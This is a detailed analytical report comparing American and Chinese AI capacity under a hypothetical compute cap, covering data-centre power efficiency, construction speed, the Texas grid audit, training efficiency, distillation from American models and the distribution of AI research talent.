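Analysts compare data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. In early November 2026, Horinger had 170 megawatts (MW) for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts (kW) each. For the same date, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gave 824 MW for 1,019,000 H100e, or 0.81 kW each, at a site in Texas where OpenAI uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Horinger therefore needs 2.6 times as much power for the same nominal computing capacity. A Chinese data centre with Abilene's computing capacity and Horinger's efficiency would need about 2.1 gigawatts (GW), 1.3 GW more than Abilene.

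The other large American sites are also more efficient than the Chinese ones, according to Epoch AI and its *AI data centers updates* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The figures below are from November 2026, except Zhangbei's, which are from July.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
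| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 3.7 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 |

Zhangbei is an extreme case because it runs on Nvidia's weakened H20s, which do far less arithmetic per watt than H100s. Wuhu also has many H20s.

These ratios are rough. About 80 percent of Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the estimate were 1.4 times too high for Horinger and 1.4 times too low for Abilene, the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.3. If the errors were reversed, it would be about 5. Chip counts are uncertain too. In a November revision, Epoch cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but left its power estimate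 almost unchanged.

Huawei's next chips may not reduce the power needed per unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger with Ascend 950DTs will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW by early 2028, or 3.6 kW per H100e. The 950DT looks worse than the older 910C on this measure partly because H100e are counted using 8-bit arithmetic, and Huawei designed the 950 to run faster in 4-bit.

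A chip also consumes power while it waits for data, so low utilization widens the gap. At the utilization estimated earlier, 11 percent for Ascends and 22 percent for Blackwells, China needs about five times as much electricity for the same useful computation. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 2.7 terawatt-hours at Horinger's efficiency and 0.5 at Abilene's, excluding cooling. Both totals are somewhat too high, because a waiting chip draws less than its full power. China generates 2.7 terawatt-hours in less than two and a half hours, so it can easily supply the extra electricity.

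### Chips already installed

A breakout that starts with installed chips needs hardly any new electricity. Operators built each site to supply its chips at full load, and a project can take over a working data centre by replacing one computing job with another. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and about 20 GW of total capacity, but it finds that their average draw is typically only 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Running the chips around the clock would use some of that margin. The local grid might struggle to supply the extra power during a heat wave, but a government could cut off other customers first.

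The exception is a project to gather scattered chips in one place. If China brought together all of its estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e, and they were as efficient as Abilene's, they would need about 530 MW, three times Horinger's current IT power. China has plenty of electricity for such a site but would need a building with the right cooling and electrical equipment.

### How quickly each country builds

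American developers have recently built large AI data centres at least as fast as Huawei has. At Huawei's Horinger site, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later. The first building at the American campus in Abilene took 16 months from land clearing. The whole Abilene campus took 29 months to reach 824 MW, while Horinger took 34 months to reach 170 MW.

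Colossus 2 was faster still. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first 239 MW to that October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site had 946 MW. xAI saved time by starting beside an existing building, so eight months is closer to a record than to a typical construction time.

Horinger's pace may reflect chip supply more than construction speed. One of its buildings was structurally complete, apart from some cooling towers, in February 2025 but wasn't running until spring 2026. Huawei may have had no reason to finish the cooling sooner if it lacked the chips to fill the building. Epoch AI estimates that buildings there take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and that a similar one at Wuhu takes 550 days. With enough chips, China could perhaps get buildings running much faster, but no Chinese AI site has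 yet done so.

Plans elsewhere in Inner Mongolia also suggest that chips are the limiting factor. Projects in operation there account for only 7.46 percent of planned investment, according to Trivium China (2026), a research firm. Trivium doubts that the planners are counting on access to Nvidia chips, so they are betting that Chinese chip production will grow quickly.

DeepSeek plans a data centre of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. At the power per chip that Epoch projects for Horinger, those chips would need less than 300 MW, far below the site's planned capacity. The capacity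 and chip figures both come from anonymous sources, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project.

Data centres are cheaper to build in China per megawatt, but not per unit of computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding the computing hardware. At Horinger's efficiency, 400 MW supports about 190,000 H100e, so the Chinese building costs roughly $12,600 per H100e. At Abilene's efficiency, 400 MW supports 494,000 H100e, so the American building costs about $8,100 per H100e.

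### On-site gas and the Texas pause

American developers avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Abilene runs on a mix of on-site natural gas and grid electricity, according to Epoch AI. Its first building opened when the campus had only a 200 MW substation, ten months before the 1 GW substation looked complete. At Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, and added batteries. The company also installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

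Local opposition is a newer obstacle, and it has reached Texas, which has more of the sites Epoch tracks than any other state. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and barred further approvals until it was finished. Developers and other large customers had asked for 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is more than five times the record demand on the state's grid. Many of the requests are surely speculative, and the audit was meant partly to identify the real projects.

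The order halted a new system for clearing the backlog. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, had been about to review projects in batches instead of one at a time. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* explains that this would have let ERCOT offer a developer part of the requested power while crews upgraded the transmission lines. ERCOT paused the first batch and said it would not approve any large data centres until after the November election, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

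The pause was narrower than a ban on construction. It didn't automatically affect existing sites or projects outside ERCOT's grid (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). State regulators also let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Abilene's last four buildings came into use in September and November, while the pause was in force, and doubled the site's capacity.

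In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state resumed issuing them in mid-November, after he lost re-election, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware described this as the end of the freeze, but the grid audit was still under way on 3 December. ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it to regulators on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

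Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor on 19 January 2027, has promised a moratorium on approvals until the legislature passes new laws. A political scientist quoted in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa* thinks she could stop only new projects, not those under construction. New York already has a one-year ban on projects above 50 MW. Such measures would not affect an immediate American breakout, but they would slow one that needed new sites unless the federal government overrode them.

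### When power would become the American limit

At the early 2026 pace, the American stock of AI chips grows by 16 million H100e a year, which requires 13 GW of new IT power at Abilene's efficiency. The table compares that with the power needed at lower rates of chip supply.

| New chips per year (H100e) | IT power at Abilene's efficiency (GW) | IT power at Horinger's efficiency (GW) |
|---|---|---|
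| 500,000 (Huawei in 2026 without foreign memory) | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 million (Huawei's forecast for 2028) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 million (low end of Huawei's optimistic scenario for 2030) | 10 | 25 |
| 16 million (American growth in early 2026) | 13 | 34 |

Nobody has a firm figure for how much AI data-centre power the United States can add in a year. If owners are installing new chips as fast as they arrive, the country already adds about 13 GW a year, and power becomes a tighter limit than chip supply only when supply exceeds 16 million H100e a year. If the country can add only 10 GW a year, that threshold falls to about 12 million H100e, and a quarter of the present chip supply would go uninstalled. More efficient chips would raise both thresholds.

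China's advantage in electricity would close the gap in new computing power only if China could make about as many H100e as the United States can plug in. That means at least 12 million a year, 12 times Huawei's forecast for 2028. Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 reaches that level, and China would then need about 25 GW of new data centres a year at Horinger's efficiency. China could probably generate the electricity, but it is much less certain that it could build and equip the data centres in time.

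Stored chips raise the same problem sooner. If an equal stock cap of 300,000 H100e let both countries store their surplus from mid-2026, China would need 5.7 GW of powered sites to restart its 2.7 million stored H100e, and the United States would need almost 18 GW to restart its 21.7 million. With only 5.7 GW each, China could restart everything, but the United States could restart only 7 million H100e. This would shrink the American lead from about seven to one to less than three to one.

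The result could reverse if both countries had destroyed their surplus and had to restart production. With Taiwan's help, new American chips would begin to arrive after five months, at 44,000 H100e a day, enough to fill a site the size of Abilene every 23 days. By the end of the first year, these chips would need 7.6 GW. The sites that held the mid-2026 stock could easily supply this if their owners had kept them ready. If other customers had taken over the buildings and grid connections, the first chips would sit unused for three months even if new sites were built as fast as Colossus 2. At Abilene's pace, no new site would open within the year.

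China would have only about 290,000 new H100e to install by then, which would need 0.6 GW at Horinger's efficiency, or about 1 GW if they were all 950DTs. It could find that much power far more easily, since about a quarter of the racks around Horinger are reportedly empty today. China might therefore have more working chips than the United States for the first year, despite making far fewer. If the cap limited only chips, the United States could prevent this by keeping its empty data centres connected to power throughout the cap.

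## Doing more with fewer chips, and following the leader

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best models are only about half a year behind. Chinese developers may be staying this close by training more efficiently, learning from American models, or using more compute than outsiders count. The explanation matters for a breakout because efficient methods would keep working under a cap, but American models would be less useful to learn from once they stopped improving.

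Uncounted compute explains part of China's apparent efficiency. Mint cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. An analyst who missed both would overestimate Chinese efficiency by a factor of about 1.8. Better methods and fast-following have to explain the rest.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. An analyst finds the American model that first matched the best Chinese model's score and counts the months between their releases. Because companies release models at uneven intervals, the nearest match may be too strong or too weak. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's scores and compare the curves.

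The most thorough series is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Several other measures compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these comparisons are a fair substitute for comparing Chinese and American models directly.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate, and NDTV reports the UK AI Security Institute's. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports the work of Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher. Business Today (2026) reports Stanford University's figure, which according to War on the Rocks is based on the Arena leaderboard, where models are ranked by users' votes.

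| Measured by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models' combined benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models' combined scores since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Mozilla | Length of task that open and closed models complete half the time | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open models and closed frontier models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
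| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models on published tests, before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | The same comparison on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Stanford | Users' preferences, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |

The private tests are probably the best guide to breakout capacity, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. A US government study in May 2026 found a gap of similar size. Arena is the worst guide, since two models can please users equally and still differ greatly in their ability to do AI research.

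The same index can give different estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. According to Epoch AI, open models match closed ones from four months earlier, but the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the eight-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

The gap also widens and narrows. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with an advance and the others work out how to copy it. In late 2026, American companies seemed to be pulling away. Epoch's latest comparison put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap could grow to nine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

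### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has layers that contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and a routing step that chooses a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it in every calculation.

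DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, training with 49 billion active parameters required 6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹², or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with every parameter active would have required about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Huawei's Horinger site, with the 11 percent utilization estimated earlier for Ascend chips, the actual run would take six days and the larger one almost seven months. This comparison exaggerates the saving from activating only some of the parameters, because a model that used all its parameters could match V4-Pro at a much smaller size.

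V4 also saves computation on attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, doubling a text's length quadruples this work. V4 merges groups of earlier tokens into single entries, and some of its layers look up only the most relevant entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 percent as much memory to store the earlier text.

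These savings are smaller for shorter texts, so they probably help less in pre-training than in reinforcement learning, where a model writes long attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The lower memory use may be especially valuable in China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory.

DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency dates from early 2025. It said it had trained a model for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says many claims about how cheap DeepSeek's R1 was are overstated. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of the computation behind OpenAI's o1, but its figure for o1 is a guess. Developers also spend most of their compute on experiments, so the cost of a final training run leaves out most of the cost of developing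 a model. V4-Pro's pre-training took more than twice as much computation as R1, so DeepSeek's recent progress has come from larger runs as well as better methods.

### How quickly methods improve

Epoch AI's data offer a rough check on the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues rely on. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Two years later, a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 points higher after training with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth as much. This implies that training efficiency improved at least 2.5-fold a year.

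Comparisons over shorter periods are much less reliable. xAI's Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and had nearly the same score, but took almost 90 times as much computation. Differences between developers can easily hide a year's progress in methods.

The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much compute is worth about 13 months of progress, ChinaTalk reports, which implies a higher rate. At that pace, better methods and additional compute together improve models each year as much as a 13-fold increase in compute alone would. If frontier developers' compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently did, better methods contributed a factor of five. If their compute grew fourfold, the factor was about three.

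The compute needed for a breakout therefore plausibly falls by a factor of 2.5 to 5 each year. After two years, a breakout that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP would need between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. At Horinger, the computing time would fall from 21 months to between four weeks and three and a half months.

### Whether better methods can make up for fewer chips

A method that both countries use doesn't change the ratio between their computing times. Epoch AI makes the same point about companies, arguing that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if rivals benefit equally from a trick. If a shared method cut C from 10²⁷ FLOP to a third of that, Horinger's computing time would fall from 21 months to seven, and Colossus 2's from three weeks to one.

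The American lead in months shrinks, though, from about 20 to less than seven. If each country also needs three months for assembly and finishing work, the ratio of their total breakout times falls from more than six to one to about three to one. Shared methods therefore help China more than the unchanged ratio of computing times suggests. The United States has less to gain because computing takes up little of its breakout time.

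China could change the ratio of computing times only with methods that American developers lacked. To offset the sevenfold American lead in chips, those methods would have to reduce C sevenfold. At 2.5-fold to fivefold progress a year, China would have to be about 15 to 25 months ahead in methods. There is little sign of such a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 that China is ahead in computational efficiency.

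A chip shortage pushes developers to look for ways to use less compute, but it also slows the search because they need compute to test new ideas. Some methods, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, which favors developers with more chips. Epoch adds that companies with more compute can run more AI systems to help with their own research. This advantage is small now but will probably grow.

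Methods are also hard to keep secret. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. Chinese developers often publish their methods. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation used for attention. American companies can read the same papers. A cap might make both countries more secretive, because a private method that cut C to a third would be as useful in a breakout as tripling the chip stock.

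### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a developer skip some of the most expensive training. American companies spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can instead train its model on an American model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

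The student model's size limits how much it can learn. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent after learning from R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The savings are much larger for narrow skills.

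Chinese companies have used distillation on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate about an Anthropic report that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and has called on Congress to make such campaigns illegal, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as important.

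The number of messages also doesn't measure how much a model improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns in Anthropic's first report had very mixed effects. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress. Practices differ between companies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly thought that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead.

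A better test began in late 2026, when American companies tightened their defences. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that the data reaching distillers had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Zhipu's next flagship model, which observers had expected in November, is now late. But the United States restricted rented compute at about the same time. A source quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) said those restrictions could delay the model into 2027. Chan told VOA that losing access to American models would mainly affect post-training for smaller updates, while losing rented compute would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, Zhipu's delay is stronger evidence of a chip shortage than of dependence on distillation.

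### How far behind China would be on its own

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed how a slowdown in American AI development would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

The analysis starts with Epoch's seven-month gap and adds the time that Chinese developers save by following American ones, as estimated by the Institute for Progress. The institute found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. (This ratio is higher than the sevenfold one for national stocks, probably because it compares only AI developers.) Given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute used evidence such as the R1 experiments to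 estimate that distillation lets Chinese developers make up 6.5 of those months.

These figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering half of the lead is therefore like having four times as many chips, the comparison 80,000 Hours uses.

ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. It calls the practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A developer that waits can buy training data and practice tasks for much less, use methods that others have already tested, and perhaps benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk would also add two months to the present gap, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The headline estimates leave out these two months. Including them, China would be about nine months behind now, and 15 or 16 months behind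 if it were not following.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits developers' compute or their use of AI to automate research. The United States would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute, American developers would lose about three months by giving up half their compute and 6.5 months by giving up three-quarters.

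In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer safety tests. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models might barely change, and the true gap, counting unreleased models, could grow. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI.

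Much of this depends on how useful distillation is, and the evidence is scarce. ChinaTalk says other estimates are similar but vary a good deal. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a gap of only three to six months. The institute's figures are consistent with the observed gap, which is close to 13 months minus 6.5, but this is weak support because the observed gap also depends on Chinese developers' own methods and on how much compute American companies use to serve customers.

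The new defences against distillation add more uncertainty. Chinese developers can still buy access to Claude from resellers, and they can train a model to reconstruct the reasoning that American companies now hide. When an American model writes software, the code and the model's actions remain visible, and a Chinese developer can check the code by running it. If the defences work, China will fall further behind without any American slowdown. Longer safety tests would then do less to slow China, because its developers would already be learning less from each American release.

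### Following under a shared cap

In ChinaTalk's scenarios, only the United States slows down, while Chinese developers can train as much as they are able to. A shared cap would restrict both countries, so the conclusion that America would keep its lead doesn't directly apply. Under a proportional freeze, America's sevenfold advantage in chips would still equal a lead of about nine months by the same conversion. If both countries were instead held to the same total stock of chips, and both reached that limit, the advantage would disappear.

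The argument about following does apply under a cap. If the cap stopped American models from improving, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and might catch up, as far as the cap allowed. After that, they would have no stronger model to imitate. American developers already work without a leader, so they would lose much less.

A Chinese breakout beyond the frozen frontier would therefore take more computation than China's recent record suggests. If following is worth a fourfold increase in chips, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to develop independently takes a follower about 2.5 × 10²⁶. At Horinger, independent development would take about 21 months of computing, compared with five for a follower. The fourfold figure describes general progress and might not apply to a single training run, but any estimate of breakout time that assumes China's recent pace is probably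 too short.

The penalty would be smaller if the cap were set below the level of existing models. Chinese developers could then use American outputs they had stored before the cap and any open models they had downloaded. They could also start following again if the United States broke out first and sold access to its new models, but a secret American project would give them much less to copy. If China broke out first, it would have no leader to follow, and the companies that had relied least on distillation would be best prepared.

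## Research talent

A country that breaks out ahead of others has no leader to follow, so it depends on its own researchers. China now employs 41 percent of the people who publish at a leading AI conference, compared with 34 percent for the United States. People who have trained very large models matter most in a short breakout, and the United States probably has more of them, but nobody has counted. Many researchers in American laboratories studied in China first, so the two countries draw partly on the same pool of talent.

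### A few hundred people or many thousands

In the breakout formula, researchers affect utilization, the computation C that the forbidden level requires, and the length of the finishing work. Good utilization and quick finishing work take a small, experienced team. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, only 31 of whom appear on all seven. OpenAI's system card for o1, which describes the model and its safety tests, has 265 authors, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Author lists leave some people out and include others who did little, but they suggest that a few hundred people can build a model near the frontier.

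Reducing C is different, because more researchers can try more ideas. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, and progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to the number of researchers. A country that lost 40 percent of its researchers would then improve only 1.9-fold a year. It would need about 4 percent more computation than with its full staff after one month, and 2.4 times as much after two years. Assuming proportionality probably exaggerates the loss, since researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for chips to run experiments. Even so, a large pool of researchers matters far more in a breakout that lasts years than in one that lasts weeks.

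The size of past training runs gives some idea of who has the relevant experience. A breakout run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about three times as large as xAI's Grok 3 run but 40 times as large as Kimi K3's pre-training run, so a Chinese team would be going further beyond its past experience than an American one. But Chinese engineers have more practice at getting large numbers of weak chips to work together, as Meituan says it did with LongCat.

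A few hires could narrow the gap in experience. Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run its model research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. But another senior researcher, whom Tencent had hired from Singapore, reportedly left after less than nine months.

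### Where conference authors train and work

The best recent data on the broader pool come from a Carnegie Endowment report by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) traces 10,280 of the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences, from first degree to current employer. It relies on career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026).

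The table combines results from Stan, Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

| | United States, 2022 | United States, 2025 | China, 2022 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traced researchers who work there | 46% | 34% | 27% | 41% |
| Share who took their first degree there | 20% | 13% | 46% | 57% |
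| Share of those graduates who work there | about 90% | about 90% | 57% | 69% |

The American share of NeurIPS authors fell while the number of authors in the United States rose, because the conference grew from 9,617 authors to 25,677 in three years. If the untraced authors are distributed like the traced ones, the number in the United States rose from about 4,400 to 8,700, and the number in China from about 2,600 to 10,500. A NeurIPS paper is probably also a weaker sign of excellence than it was in 2022, because so many more people have one.

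The sample leaves out 60 percent of the authors, who may differ from those it includes. It also misses anyone who doesn't publish, a serious gap for a breakout estimate. Leading American companies keep secret much of what they learn from their largest runs, while Chinese developers often publish their methods. The study therefore probably understates the American position among the few hundred people who matter most in a short breakout.

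MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, an earlier study of the 2022 conference, found that the United States was by far the leading destination for a narrower group, roughly the top 2 percent of researchers. But that result is four years old, and China's share of the wider group has grown by half since then.

Broader measures favor China more strongly. China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and its numbers are growing faster, according to The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that China's AI research workforce, counted from publications, grew from under 10,000 people in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. Mainland China and Hong Kong together produced more than half of the papers at another AI conference in 2026, and the United States about 32 percent, according to The Star's *‘Basically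 a Chinese racket’* (2026). These figures are good evidence that China could staff a long research effort, but they show little about how many of these people could keep a run going on 100,000 chips.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's staff show how far China can train frontier researchers without American universities. Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of the company's 356 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was 55.2 percent a year earlier, when there were fewer authors. Because records were missing for 85 authors, the true share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent.

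Experience abroad may be more common in the core team. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors who had ever held an American affiliation were the most cited in the company, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them are now in China.

Johnston and Zegart also found that time spent in the United States didn't predict whether a researcher stayed there. This is weak evidence, because only 13 authors had spent five years or more in the country. Everyone in the study had also worked on a DeepSeek paper, so the study can't show how many similar researchers stayed in America and joined OpenAI or Google. Citations are also a poor measure of skill here. The median author's citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

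### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang found that the share with a Chinese first degree had since risen by four percentage points. If the two studies are comparable, the share is now about 42 percent, or 1,500 of the roughly 3,500 researchers traced in the United States. About 1,200 of the 3,500 earned their first degree in America.

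Most Chinese AI researchers who came to the United States earlier have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten who moved to Chinese institutions were influential, however, and include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

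The sample is small and covers only people who had settled in the United States by 2019, so it can't show whether younger researchers are still coming. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share never leave China, and the rise in Chinese retention from 57 to 69 percent supports their view.

Ma and Yang's study found that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person "made the opposite journey", according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes this person as someone who moved from the United States to China, which could include Chinese researchers returning home. The person is more likely an American-educated researcher working in China, since both articles are about China's difficulty in attracting foreigners.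 If so, the ratio doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return.

### What a crisis would do to them

China has made it harder for its researchers to leave. Since early 2026, some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September officials had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China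 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These travel restrictions would help China keep its existing teams together in a breakout, but they can't bring home the Chinese researchers who work in America. They might even discourage those researchers from returning, because anyone who goes back may be unable to leave again. That is conjecture, although reports on the restrictions suggest that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers.

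American policy pushes some researchers away from the United States. For years, the country has limited visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to China's military, according to InfoCom. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign specialists need to work in the country, Stan reports. Conference data may not show the effects yet, because many of the researchers made their decisions years before these changes, EdexLive notes.

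The best evidence of how Chinese researchers respond to pressure comes from the years after 2018, when they faced visa delays, talk of a complete ban on Chinese students and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Yet 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed. Departures may have increased since then. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ đánh mất những bộ óc hàng đầu* cites a count of 668 scientists of Chinese origin who left tenured or tenure-track posts in the United States between 2022 and 2026. That count covers all the sciences, however, and includes some who went to countries other than China.

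A breakout would put the 1,500 traced researchers under much more pressure than anything since 2018, and any estimate of the result is a guess. If a third of them moved to China, the country would have about 4,600 traced researchers to the United States' 3,000, up from a lead of 4,100 to 3,500. If all of them moved, China would lead by 5,600 to 2,000. Neither could happen within a few weeks, and China might not trust everyone who came or find work for them quickly.

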